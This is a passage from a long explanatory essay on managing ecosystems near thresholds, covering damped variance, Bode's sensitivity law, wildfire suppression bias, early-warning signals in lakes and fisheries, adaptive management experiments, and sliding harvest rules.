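In the rangeland model, grass competes with woody plants, and heavy grazing during a drought can let the woody plants take over permanently. The manager keeps the grass steady by burning, cutting or poisoning the woody plants. As the number of cattle rose, grass declined gradually if the manager left its fast swings alone, but it disappeared entirely past a certain herd size if the manager damped them.

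Carpenter and colleagues also simulated a rangeland manager who did the opposite, damping the slow swings and accepting larger fast ones. Grass stayed plentiful across the whole range of herd sizes. I find this the most useful result in the paper because this manager was also controlling variation.

The harm came from replacing fast swings with slow ones, not from control itself. This claim is narrower than Holling and Meffe's, and more useful to managers because they can tolerate a poor year more easily than a poor decade.

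The models are a limited test of that claim. Their makers built thresholds into all three, and Holling himself helped develop the rangeland model. The simulated managers also damped fast swings only in ways that enlarged slow ones, so the results don't apply to someone who reduces both. A town that kept more phosphorus out of its lake every year would lower the average load, and probably the swings too. The trade-off does appear elsewhere, for example in *Should I stay or should I go?*, a model of foragers who move between two habitats.

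### Six effects of controlling variance

Carpenter and colleagues list six ways in which controlling variance can do harm. Their simulations demonstrate only the first two.

| Effect | How it does harm | Support in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Slower swings | Damping fast swings enlarges slow ones, which may cross a threshold | All three models |
| Smaller safe operating space | The system collapses at a lower load, catch or herd size | All three models |
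| Less learning | Managers rarely see how the system behaves under different conditions | Research on adaptive management, which means running policies as experiments |
| Weaker warnings | Variance often rises near a threshold, so suppressing it can hide the danger | Research on early-warning signals |
| Lock-in | People adapt to steady conditions and respond poorly to gradual change | Irrigation schemes in Australia and Nepal |
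| Less hardiness | Species that seldom meet moderate stress lose the capacity to cope with it | Research on how species differ in their responses to shocks |

Irrigation farmers in Australia's Goulburn–Broken catchment grew cash crops and coped well with the usual swings in prices and weather, but their uniform way of farming gradually made the groundwater salty and brought the whole region close to a threshold. Rice growers in Nepal's Pumpa irrigation scheme had adapted closely to particular fluctuations in rainfall and river flow, which left them vulnerable to long-term changes in the climate and in how people managed the water. Neither case shows that reducing variation caused the problem, because specialising in one crop can have the same result.

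The loss of learning is the easiest of the six to believe because it does not depend on a hidden threshold. It would also affect an AI steward, since one trained on forty years of records from a steady fishery would have little evidence about what happens when the stock is low.

### Bode's law

Carpenter and colleagues explain the trade-off between fast and slow swings by analogy with the engineer Hendrik Bode's result about feedback controllers, which are devices that measure a system and correct its errors. Engineers calculate a sensitivity, S, for each frequency of disturbance. S is the factor by which control multiplies the disturbance, so control halves it when S is 0.5 and doubles it when S is 2.

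Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, derive the law for controllers that act in discrete steps, as a manager who sets a quota once a year does. If the system is linear and stable without control, and the controller's response takes at least one step to have an effect, then

average of ln S over all frequencies = 0

The logarithm is negative where control reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the negative and positive parts must cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed raises another.

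Suppose a controller halves disturbances over three quarters of the frequency range. If m is the average factor over the remaining quarter, then

¾ × ln(½) + ¼ × ln(m) = 0

which gives m = 2³ = 8. The controller multiplies the remaining disturbances eightfold on average. (This is a geometric average, so some frequencies may do better and others worse.) If the original disturbances were equally strong at every frequency, the total variance would rise to at least 16 times what it was without control.

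For disturbances like these, no controller of this kind can reduce the total variance. Each shock is unrelated to the one before, so reacting to the last shock does nothing to prevent the next. Feedback helps when disturbances are concentrated at some frequencies. Khammash (2016) explains in *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* that good designs put the amplification where disturbances are rare. The simulated managers did the reverse, amplifying the slow swings that already dominate many ecological records.

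Reducing some disturbances amplifies others more if the system would be unstable without control. One of Emami-Naeini and de Roover's examples is a magnetic levitation system, for which the average of ln S is 0.2 instead of zero. Halving disturbances over three quarters of the range would then multiply the rest almost eighteenfold. If Clark and colleagues were right about the budworm, New Brunswick's sprayed forest was similarly unstable without control, since only continual spraying kept it as it was.

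In living things too, robustness to one kind of disturbance can come with fragility to another. Khammash describes an experiment in which yeast, which copes well with steadily rising osmotic stress, grew very poorly when the stress came and went at a particular frequency. He also argues that changing a system's structure can achieve more than improving its controller. The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, was so unstable that design teams from several companies failed to find a controller that met the usual safety margins. A more conventional airframe would have made the problem much easier.

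The law has exceptions even among linear systems. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (2025) describes a controller for repeating disturbances. The controller's total is below zero, so it removes more variation than it adds. In discrete time, this requires responding within the same step, which a manager who works from last year's survey cannot do. Advance warning of a shock would help such a manager, but faster computing would not.

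Bode's law is only an analogy for ecosystems, because ecosystems are not linear. In a linear system, a disturbance twice as large has twice the effect, and a slow disturbance produces only slow swings. In a lake, phosphorus can build up slowly and then cause a sudden change, so the law doesn't guarantee that less variation at some frequencies will be balanced by more at others. A linear system also has no thresholds between stable states, so the law can't predict that an ecosystem will cross one. Even where the law holds, it doesn't determine which frequencies will have more variation.

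Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that no equally complete theory exists for nonlinear systems, but their table of the six effects describes an increase in slow swings as guaranteed. That claim is too strong for a real lake. The simulations are better evidence than the law because they at least include thresholds.

### Why the fires that escape are the worst ones

Firefighting in the American West is one of the largest attempts to suppress natural variation. Many dry forests there used to burn every decade or two, mostly at low intensity. From the early twentieth century, federal agencies tried to put out every fire, and for decades they largely succeeded.

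The usual explanation for today's severe fires is that putting out earlier fires let dead wood and young trees build up, which made later fires harder to stop. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes a second mechanism, called the suppression bias. Firefighters easily put out mild fires but can do little about intense ones in hot, windy weather, so the fires that escape are mostly extreme, even if no fuel has built up. Levees similarly hold back small floods, so the floods that get past them are mostly large.

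The study used a simulation because almost every real landscape has had some firefighting. Each simulated fire started on a random day in a 150-day season, with its own wind and moisture, and spread as an ellipse across a uniform slope. The program ran each fire under five policies. The first had no firefighting. Under the next three, crews arrived after four hours, two hours or one hour, and if the fire escaped them, they slowed it by an amount that depended on its intensity. Under the fifth, "progressive" policy, crews mostly left mild fire alone and concentrated on more intense fire, up to the intensity at which nobody could stop it.

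The team repeated this for 25 levels of dryness and 25 levels of fuel, with five million simulated fires for each range. They measured severity on a scale from zero (unburned) to three. The strongest firefighting policy more than doubled the share of each fire that burned at high severity, and raised average severity by about 0.2 points. Without firefighting, raising severity that much would take 102 years of either warming or fuel build-up. The warming figure assumes very high emissions, so it would be longer if warming were slower.

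Burned area also grew faster under strong firefighting as the simulated climate dried. It doubled every 14 years, compared with every 39 years without firefighting and every 44 under the progressive policy. But it grew from a much smaller base, and the team's summary, *The fire suppression bias*, points out that firefighting still reduced the total area burned.

The average severity of fires can rise even as the area that burns severely shrinks. Suppose that without firefighters, fires would burn 10,000 hectares, 2,000 of them severely. Firefighters save 7,000 of the 8,000 hectares that would have burned mildly and 500 of the 2,000 that would have burned severely. The severely burned share of the total burned area rises from 20 to 60 per cent, although the severely burned area falls from 2,000 to 1,500 hectares.

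Each simulated fire is independent of earlier ones, so the forest can't become more fragile over time. This means the simulation is not evidence that firefighting makes a forest less resilient. The bias could still harm plants that depend on mild fires, because they would rarely get one. It could also make people unlikely to support letting any fire burn, because they would see only terrible ones. Kreider and colleagues think their estimate is conservative, because fuel would build up faster where crews put out more fires.

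Models that do include the effect of past fires give mixed support to that argument. In *Vegetation-fire feedback reduces projected area burned under climate change*, a simulation of the Sierra Nevada in California, earlier fires reduced the area that burned later but made little difference to average severity. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* simulated a Mediterranean landscape where strong, active firefighting cut the burned area by up to 89 per cent and also reduced the share burned by large fires.

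These results depend heavily on how much firefighters can achieve on the worst days, and field evidence on that point supports Kreider and colleagues. US agencies contain 97 to 99 per cent of fires before they reach 121 hectares, and the largest 1 per cent of fires account for 98 per cent of the area burned. *Fire lines adjacent to aspen are unlikely to hold*, a 2026 study of 2019–2023 fires in the southern Rocky Mountains, found that extreme conditions largely predicted whether fire lines held and that vegetation type mattered little.

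NRFSN (2026), a fire-science network in the northern Rockies, already tells fire managers in a brief that letting fires burn in less extreme conditions can reverse the effects of suppression, and lists this as a "key management finding". The simulation supports this for fire severity, but the brief applies it to real forests, where the evidence is thinner.

### Where park managers let fires burn

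The best field evidence comes from the Illilouette Creek basin in Yosemite National Park. Only eight hectares are known to have burned there between 1880 and 1973. In 1972 the park began letting many lightning fires burn, and within about forty years fire had reached roughly three quarters of the vegetated area. Sequoia and Kings Canyon National Parks started a similar programme, which included the Sugarloaf basin, in 1968.

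Stephens, Thompson and colleagues reviewed the results of both programmes in *Fire, water, and biodiversity in the Sierra Nevada* (2021). High-severity fire made up 14 per cent of the burned area in Illilouette and 16 per cent in Sugarloaf, compared with 27 per cent elsewhere in the Sierra Nevada from 1984 to 2018. The suppression bias would produce a difference in this direction, but so would fuel build-up elsewhere, since frequent fires use up fuel.

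Illilouette's first large fire under the new policy, in 1974, is harder to reconcile with the fuel explanation. It burned nearly 1,600 hectares after about a century of suppression, but only 9 per cent of that area burned severely. If suppression had already pushed the forest past a threshold, a much larger share should have burned severely. At least in this basin, the changes caused by suppression were still reversible.

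The basin also lost few trees in a drought. In *Managed Wildfire Effects on Forest Resilience and Water in the Sierra Nevada*, Boisramé, Thompson and colleagues (2017) counted about 13 newly dead trees per square kilometre of forest there in 2015, compared with 288 in three neighbouring watersheds where fires had been rare. Fewer trees were competing for water in the basin, so each one had more. The paper connects these results to Holling and Meffe's argument, reasonably, since a forest that had burned often seems to have withstood a different kind of shock better. But another watershed with almost no fire had only 14 deaths per square kilometre, probably because it lies higher up, and Boisramé and colleagues thought it too early to credit the fire policy directly.

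Illilouette also differs from most of the Sierra Nevada in ways that could reduce severe fire. Nobody has ever logged it, and according to National Parks Traveler, the park chose it partly because granite walls stop fires from spreading out of the basin. The 27 per cent figure comes from a whole mountain range with many kinds of forest and land use. Park staff also put out some of Illilouette's fires, for instance when smoke became a problem.

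The two basins also responded differently. Conifer forest shrank from 82 to 62 per cent of Illilouette as shrubs and meadows replaced trees, but only from 83 to 82 per cent of Sugarloaf. Sugarloaf is drier and less productive, and managers had suppressed many of its fires in the previous 15 years.

Whether Illilouette's change counts as a success depends on what people want from the forest. *Multi-scale assessment of wildfire use on carbon stocks in the Sierra Nevada* (Nesbit, Collins and colleagues, 2025) compares Illilouette with a second basin where managers let some fires burn, and with Badger, a nearby area that has remained largely unburned since at least 1930. Live carbon fell by an average of 22 to 48 per cent in the basins with fire, depending on the basin and the scale of measurement. Badger held more carbon, and its stocks stayed fairly constant. Nesbit and colleagues think the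 carbon that survived fire may be safer from future disturbances, and that many of the new openings were open land before suppression began. They may be right, but on carbon alone Badger has done better so far, and it has not collapsed after more than ninety years with very little fire.

### Disagreements about fuel and firefighting

Two studies from 2026 reach very different conclusions about giant sequoias, which can live for more than 3,000 years. *Previous prescribed burns saved thousands of ancient sequoias during historically unprecedented wildfires* credits deliberate low-intensity burning with protecting mature trees during two years when wildfires killed an estimated 13 to 19 per cent of them. *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem* found no relationship between the time since a grove last burned and the percentage of it that burned severely. It also found that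 the groves still burn less at every severity than they did before 1910, and that prescribed burns did little to help young sequoias grow.

Part of the conflict comes from comparing different outcomes, since a burn can save old trees without producing young ones. The lack of a link between fire severity and time since the last fire is a more serious challenge to the idea that fuel build-up causes severe fires, but it does not count against the suppression bias. If weather matters more than fuel, it matters even more that the fires that escape suppression tend to burn in the worst weather.

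Other field studies suggest that both matter. *Extreme Weather Magnifies the Effects of Forest Structure on Wildfire*, a 2025 study of five fires in and around California's Plumas National Forest, found that forest structure affected fire severity more in extreme weather, and that industrial forests burned more severely. In *Severity of a megafire reduced by interactions of wildland fire suppression operations*, Harris, Farris and colleagues (2024) concluded that firefighting and earlier burns together made one very large fire less severe.

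The field evidence supports letting some fires burn in some forests, but it does not show that suppressing fire caused a hidden loss of resilience. *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity*, a 2025 review, reports that long-term monitoring of suppression's effects is still rare and its results undetermined.

### A comparison that could settle it

A convincing test would need many similar watersheds and a random choice of where to let fires burn. Otherwise, managers will tend to choose places like Illilouette, where fire is least likely to escape. By 2015, three national forests in the southern Sierra Nevada had proposed using managed wildfire on more than half their land. If agencies can't introduce such a policy everywhere at once, they could randomize the order in which places adopt it.

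Researchers would then need to compare the total area that burned severely, as well as the share of burned area that did, and follow both groups through the same droughts and heatwaves. They would also need to check whether the forest grew back, because a severe fire is not a collapse if the forest returns. To separate the suppression bias from fuel build-up, they could resume firefighting in some recently burned watersheds. Any immediate rise in the severe share would reflect the bias, while a rise over decades would point to fuel build-up.

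Researchers could test the general claim more directly in lakes. They could give two groups of small lakes the same average phosphorus load, smooth the short-term swings in one group, and see which group turned murky first. But the dangerous swings in the model lasted longer than six years, so the experiment would probably take decades.

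## Can a manager find the limits without crossing them?

Experiments that take decades are little help to someone who has to set a quota this year. A manager can look for a threshold by watching how the system recovers from ordinary disturbances, or by deliberately changing something and measuring the response. Watching is safe, but it has a poor record outside carefully designed experiments. Managers can learn much more from deliberate changes, but they have rarely made them.

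### Why recovery slows near a threshold

In the one-equation fishery, a stock slightly below its stable level recovers because it grows by more than the fleet takes. That surplus shrinks as the quota rises, so recovery is about three times slower under a quota of 90 kilotonnes than with no fishing. The recovery rate falls to zero at a quota of 100 kilotonnes, where the stable state meets the threshold. Researchers call this decline in the recovery rate "critical slowing down".

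Slower recovery also changes the ordinary ups and downs of the stock. If y is the gap between the stock and its stable level, then approximately

y next year = φ × y this year + a new shock

where φ is the share of the gap that remains after a year. It is about 0.67 with no fishing and 0.88 with a quota of 90, so each year resembles the one before more closely. Shocks also pile up, because the stock has not recovered from one when the next arrives. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 20 kilotonnes, the stock itself has a standard deviation of 20/√(1 − φ²), which is 27 kilotonnes with no fishing and 42 with a quota of 90. A rise in φ or in the variance can therefore be an early-warning signal, and a manager can calculate both without knowing r, K or even what is wrong.

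But this takes a lot of data. An estimate of φ from 20 yearly surveys has a standard error of about 0.17 in the unfished stock and 0.11 under the quota of 90, while the true values of φ differ by only 0.21. A manager with 20 years of surveys from before the quota and 20 from after it could easily miss the change, even if every survey were exact.

These methods also depend on how the system approaches its threshold. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) lists their assumptions: conditions change slowly and in a consistent direction, shocks are small and simple, and measurements are frequent and accurate. A single large shock or a sudden change in policy can push a system over its threshold without any earlier slowing. In the fishery where r was really 0.35, the quota of 90 left no stable state for the stock to return to, so there was no recovery to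 slow down.

### Warnings from Peter Lake

Some of the best evidence that these signals occur in nature comes from Peter Lake in Michigan. In 2008 small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass, a species that eats other fish. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues added 12 bass that summer and 30 the next, as they report in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). The adults produced young that numbered about 1,280 by late August 2009. As these grew, the small fish gathered in shoals and became scarce. By August 2010 the lake resembled a neighbouring one that bass had dominated throughout.

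Floating sensors in both lakes measured chlorophyll, which indicates the amount of algae, every five minutes. In 2009 and early 2010, chlorophyll was at times much more variable in Peter Lake than in the neighbouring lake, and its recovery rate fell close to zero for weeks. Slow swings in chlorophyll also grew relative to fast ones. These signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

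A warning before the change began would have been more impressive. The team had already added 27 of the 42 bass by July 2009, when recovery first slowed almost to nothing. The experiment did not test whether removing the bass would have helped. Carpenter and colleagues also described their conditions as ideal. They pushed the lake slowly, measured it constantly, and could compare it with a lake that had the same weather. Carpenter acknowledged in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that such intense monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

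A later experiment tested whether people could act on a warning in time. In *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings* (2017), a team led by the ecologist Michael Pace gradually fertilised one lake, left a second alone and fertilised a third continuously. The team stopped fertilising the first lake when its indicators passed limits set in advance, and its algae soon declined to about the level in the unfertilised lake. The third lake had a large bloom. According to Samarrai's *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* (2017), the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

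So a warning can come early enough to act on. But the lake recovered as soon as the fertiliser stopped, which means it had little hysteresis. A manager who waited for the water to turn green might also have saved it. Warnings matter most in systems that recover less easily. Pace thought it would be better to keep the nutrients out from the start.

The lead time also varies widely. Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, reported on six whole-lake fertiliser experiments, five of which produced blooms. In all but one case, at least one indicator rose before the algae peaked, but the warnings came anywhere from 1 to 61 days ahead. With two months' warning, a manager has time to treat the lake or cut off a source of nutrients, but one day barely leaves time to close a beach.

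Peter Lake may not even have a sharp threshold for nutrients. *Long-term studies and reproducibility*, by Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson, reports that researchers fertilised the lake in nine years of a 33-year study, and that in seven of those years the seasonal average amount of algae rose in proportion to the nutrients. That looks more like a gradual response than a jump, though a seasonal average could hide a sudden change in midsummer.

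### How common are thresholds in field data?

If most ecosystems respond gradually, searching for thresholds is a poor use of a manager's time. Hillebrand and colleagues (2020), in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*, combined 36 meta-analyses, containing 4,601 measurements of how ecosystems responded to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. In 23 of the 36, the response changed as the pressure increased. The team then looked for two signs of a threshold. Eight meta-analyses showed the first, a change in how widely responses varied, but only three of those fitted the idea of a new kind of response beyond some level of pressure. None showed the second, a split of the responses into two separate groups, which two stable states would be expected to produce.

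These results don't show that thresholds are rare. If ten lakes each turn murky suddenly, but at ten different levels of phosphorus, the share of murky lakes in the pooled data will rise smoothly. When Hillebrand and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data with known thresholds, even moderate noise hid them. Lade and colleagues made this point in a reply, *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces* (2021), and cited many individual ecosystems with documented thresholds.

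Both sides are partly right. Particular lakes and fisheries can have thresholds, but those thresholds vary too much for a manager to use a figure from another ecosystem. The meta-analyses also included large responses to very small pressures, so staying below a supposed threshold may not prevent harm.

Long records from individual lakes test the warnings more directly. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined total plant plankton and total animal plankton in each of nine well-studied lakes, which gave 18 cases. Only four had an abrupt change with the marks of a true threshold, including two distinct states and signs of hysteresis.

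They then tried the warning methods on 44 records that led up to a transition and 242 that did not. Most indicators did no better than chance, even though the team had processed the data in whatever way gave the best predictions for the lakes that did change. Indicators that combined several kinds of plankton did slightly better than those based on one. A machine-learning model performed poorly. The typical record covered 17 years, which is longer than the records many managers have.

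### Can machine learning find better warnings?

Since then, researchers have trained larger models on simulated collapses, hoping to detect patterns that variance and φ miss. *Echoes Before Collapse* (2025) presents a model that detects flickering, in which a system near a threshold jumps back and forth between two states. In six simulated systems that were not in its training data, the model distinguished real flickering from a deliberately misleading imitation much better than rising variance did. It also detected flickering before the transition in three real records. However, flickering is a late sign, because the system is already moving in and out of the state that the manager wants to avoid.

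*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) presents TipPFN, a model trained on about 3.7 million simulated tasks to estimate how close a system is to a threshold. The model can also use examples of how the same system behaved on other occasions. The researchers scored each method by the probability that it ranks a system approaching a threshold as riskier than one that is not. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

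| Test | Rising variance | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated harvested population | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Simulated Atlantic circulation under rapid change | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Water fleas approaching extinction | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Noisy laboratory system | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Brain recordings before seizures | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

*Scores from Sevinchan and colleagues, averaged over several lead times.*

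TipPFN clearly improves on rising variance in most of the simulations. On the three sets of real data in the table, it does well only with the water fleas, and only when it has examples. This is a serious limitation for a manager, because the most useful examples are ones in which the system collapsed, and a fishery that has never collapsed cannot supply any. Simulated examples worked at least as well as real ones for the water fleas, so a good simulation might fill the gap. But scores fell when the examples came from a different version of the same kind of system, which is what a manager with a slightly wrong simulation would have. (Several of the researchers work for a company that develops such models. They also note that part of TipPFN's advantage in the simulations came from extra variables that carried information about the pressure on the system.)

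In honeybee colonies, a real warning sign of collapse has turned out to be of little use. Sensors can record hive temperature cheaply and often, and earlier research had proposed using it to predict colony deaths. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) found in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* that, in the standard mathematical models, a colony recovers more slowly from disturbances as it nears collapse. Detecting this reliably in simulations, however, required longer and more frequent records than beekeepers usually have. In real hives the expected trends appeared, but they barely distinguished the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature was a slightly better predictor, but still a modest one.

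False alarms are a bigger problem when collapses are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 fisheries are approaching a threshold. A method that detects 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others will produce 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only about 7 per cent of its alarms will be correct. If cutting the catch would prevent a collapse, responding to an alarm is still worthwhile when the collapse would do more than about 13 times as much harm as the cut.

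Someone looking at all 1,000 fisheries can accept that more easily than crews in the 99 that lose income needlessly. Du Plessis and colleagues note that false alarms can also make people stop trusting a warning system, and that machine-learning models are still prone to them in situations unlike their training data. A 2026 review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, recommends giving managers a probability instead of an alarm. An accurate probability would help them weigh the consequences. A manager who has smoothed out a system's fluctuations may also have removed the signal that all these methods need.

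### What a steady fishery can't teach

In a 1978 book, Holling and his collaborators argued for adaptive management, which means running policies as experiments. Carl Walters, one of the fisheries scientists who made the 1993 argument about overexploitation, developed the mathematics in a 1986 book. In the passive form, a manager fits a model to past records, follows the policy that looks best, and updates the model as new data arrive. In the active form, the manager chooses policies partly to learn from the results.

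The difference is large when a fishery has been steady. Suppose the fleet has taken 20 per cent of the stock every year, the stock has stayed at 500 kilotonnes and the catch at 100. From this record the manager can learn only that a stock of 500 grows by 100 a year:

r × 500 × (1 − 500/K) = 100

This is one equation with two unknowns. It holds if r = 0.4 and K = 1,000, in which case the stock is already at its best level. It also holds if r = 0.3 and K = 1,500, in which case the best stock is 750 and would yield 112.5 a year. Another fifty years of the same policy would only confirm the same equation. To tell the two cases apart, the manager has to let the stock change:

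| Stock | Yearly growth if r = 0.4, K = 1,000 | Yearly growth if r = 0.3, K = 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 96 | 88 |
| 500 | 100 | 100 |
| 600 | 96 | 108 |
| 750 | 75 | 112.5 |

*All figures in kilotonnes.*

The answer would also show whether a fixed quota of 100 is safe. Suppose the manager first lets the stock grow to 750. If K is 1,500, the stock will keep growing to 1,000 under that quota, and could then lose almost half its fish without reaching the threshold. If K is 1,000, the stock will fall back towards 500, where any bad year could start a collapse.

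A cautious experiment takes a long time to produce a clear result. If surveys are typically wrong by 10 per cent, the manager would have to hold the stock at 600 for about 14 years before the difference in total growth reached twice the likely error. At 750 it would take about six years, and varying weather would lengthen both periods.

The bolder experiment also sacrifices a lot of catch. If K is 1,500, the manager can reach a stock of 750 by closing the fishery for about 2.3 years, forgoing about 230 kilotonnes of fish. The larger stock then yields an extra 12.5 kilotonnes a year, so the fleet needs another 18 years to recover its losses. If K is 1,000, the fleet loses a little under two years' catch and the experiment confirms that the old policy was right. A minister facing an election in four years has little reason to try this, while a steward responsible for the fishery for fifty years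 has much more. However, the crews who give up their income may not be the ones who benefit.

A natural shock sometimes lets a manager estimate the carrying capacity, K, with less loss than a deliberate experiment. If a bad year cuts the stock to 450 and the fleet keeps taking 20 per cent of it each year, the shortfall from the stock's usual level shrinks by about 20 per cent a year if K is 1,000, but only about 10 per cent if K is 1,500. A manager who quickly offsets every such shock loses the chance to learn which value of K is right.

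### How experimental management fared

Walters became one of the sharpest critics of how people used adaptive management. In 1997 he reviewed 25 attempts to plan it for rivers and coasts, all of which he had taken part in. Only seven had led to large experiments, and he thought only two of those were well designed. Ten years later he reported that most of about 100 attempts had never reached an experiment. He blamed a lack of money for monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and too few people willing to do the hard work of leading a programme.

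The political scientist Kai Lee, who had tried to use adaptive management while serving as a decision maker, similarly concluded in *Appraising Adaptive Management* (Lee 1999) that it had been more influential as an idea than as a practice. The Northwest Power Planning Council adopted it in 1984 to protect salmon in the Columbia River basin, but lawsuits over endangered species diverted the effort in 1990, before the experiments got very far. The US Forest Service set aside special areas for adaptive management in its Pacific forests, but Lee thought the phrase had become a buzzword there for ordinary planning and trial and error.

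Lee put most of the blame on conflict. An experiment reveals what managers are doing and whose interests it serves, so people who fear the answer have a reason to obstruct it. Managers usually earn rewards for pursuing a goal steadily, not for discovering that they were wrong. Environmentalists could be just as reluctant to admit ignorance, because certainty helped them force agencies to act. Lee advised opponents to agree on which questions they wanted answered before designing the experiment, but most programmes did the reverse.

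Lee's best example of success is a fishery off northwest Australia where catches of valuable bottom-dwelling fish had declined. From 1988 the scientist Keith Sainsbury compared four explanations, one of which was that trawl nets had destroyed the seabed habitat the fish needed. The best policy depended heavily on which explanation was true, so he calculated that the right experiment could quadruple the expected value of the catch. The experiment went ahead, one explanation gained strong support, and the authorities changed the regulations. The whole process took about a decade. It helped that people could measure success by the value of the catch, which is rare in environmental disputes.

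Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River, is a more typical case. Since 1963 it has trapped most of the sand that used to rebuild sandbars in the Grand Canyon. In the spring of 1996 the US Department of the Interior released a week-long flood to restore habitat along the river, and scientists monitored the results closely. The bars grew, but much of the added sand came from the lower parts of existing bars. Planners had expected it to come from the riverbed, where they thought sand had accumulated for years. Much of the added sand soon washed away.

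Managers learned from this and timed later floods to follow new sand washing in from the river's tributaries. They released floods in 2004, 2008, five autumns between 2012 and 2018, and April 2023. Sandbars have generally grown after these floods and eroded in between, so the experiments have improved the timing but haven't solved the problem. The floods also had side effects. Non-native trout, which compete with native fish and eat their young, became much more numerous after the spring flood of 2008, and engineers found damage in the dam's release pipes after the 2023 flood. Each flood also sends some water around the turbines, so the dam generates less electricity, and that loss is harder to accept when Lake Powell is as low as it was in 2026.

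Careful comparison matters because people usually act when things are at their worst. Lee points out that some improvement is then likely whatever they do. A manager who closes a fishery after its worst season may therefore credit the closure for an improvement that was due to chance.

### When there is only one

Ecologists could fertilise Peter Lake in nine different years because it kept recovering. Even if it had not, many other small lakes would have remained. If 100 similar lakes need protection, pushing one past its threshold sacrifices that lake but may help save the other 99. If there is only one system and it does not recover, the manager would learn where the threshold was only when it was too late to use that information.

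This is a strong argument against experiments that move an irreplaceable system towards danger, but many useful experiments move it away from danger. In the example above, the manager told the two cases apart by letting the stock grow, which cost money but did not put the fish at risk. But the manager can't learn from growth at 750 kilotonnes whether the fish would stop reproducing properly at 150. A manager with only one stock may have to accept not knowing this and keep the stock well above such low levels.

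Short experiments are safer than long ones. Du Plessis and colleagues note that a system can sometimes cross a threshold briefly without tipping into a new state. In the fishery with a quota of 90, a stock that has fallen to 300 is below its threshold of 342, but it still grows by 84 a year before the catch. It will recover if the manager notices in time to cut the quota to 70 and people accept the cut. Trying a policy in one bay or one block of forest also limits the damage, although fish and insects move, so the result may not hold for the whole system.

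A manager can combine the two approaches, as Pace's team did, by pushing a system slowly and stopping when a warning appears. But the indicators gave no warning in one of the six lake experiments. That risk is tolerable in a lake that clears within weeks, but the method is a poor safeguard for the only stock of its kind.

Refusing to experiment also has a drawback, because people may find it harder to agree on limits that nobody can locate. Lade and colleagues are fairly optimistic about such agreement, citing experiments in Colombian fishing communities where knowing that a threshold existed was enough for people to avoid it. But Du Plessis and colleagues cite research in which people were likely to cooperate less when they were less sure where the threshold was.

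## Can better feedback rules keep a system productive and safe?

A manager who can't locate a threshold still has to decide how many fish people may catch next year. A feedback rule specifies in advance what the manager will do in response to each possible measurement. If poor measurement and politics caused the major fishery collapses, reliable surveys and a rule that ministers can't easily override should prevent most such collapses.

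### How a modern harvest rule works

Taking a fixed 20 per cent of the stock each year is much safer than taking a fixed quota. Most modern rules also lower the percentage when the stock is small. Under the 40–10 rule, which managers apply to many bottom-dwelling fish off the US Pacific coast, catches shrink progressively once the estimated stock is below 40 per cent of its unfished size, and fishing stops at 10 per cent.

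In the one-equation fishery, where the unfished stock is 1,000 kilotonnes, a simple rule of this kind takes 20 per cent of any stock above 400. For an estimated stock N between 100 and 400, it takes

share caught = 20% × (N − 100)/300

| Estimated stock | Share caught | Catch | Yearly growth if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 20% | 80 | 96 |
| 300 | 13.3% | 40 | 84 |
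| 200 | 6.7% | 13 | 64 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

*Stocks, catches and growth in kilotonnes.*

A stock that has fallen to 200 grows back to 400 in about 5.4 years under this sliding rule, compared with nine years if the fleet keeps taking 20 per cent.

The rule also tolerates large mistakes. Suppose r is really 0.2, half of what the manager believes, and every survey overestimates the stock by 50 per cent. A flat 20 per cent would eventually wipe out this population even with perfect surveys. Under the sliding rule, the stock settles at about 176 kilotonnes and yields 29 a year. The fishery could yield 50, so this is a poor result, but the stock doesn't collapse.

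Overestimates do the most damage when the stock is low. If 200 kilotonnes of fish look like 300, the fleet takes 40 instead of 13. The rule stops fishing at 100 kilotonnes, so it also offers little protection if the population has a threshold well above that level.

### Testing a rule before using it

Fisheries scientists now test many rules in simulation before using them, a method called management strategy evaluation. They write a model of the fish and treat it as the truth. Each simulated year, the program produces a survey with realistic errors, and a simulated manager who sees only the survey estimates the stock and applies the rule to set a quota. The simulated fleet then fishes, perhaps exceeding the quota a little. After several decades, the program records the average catch, how much it varied and whether the stock fell too low. The scientists repeat this with different growth rates,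 survey errors and climates, and compare several rules under all of these conditions.

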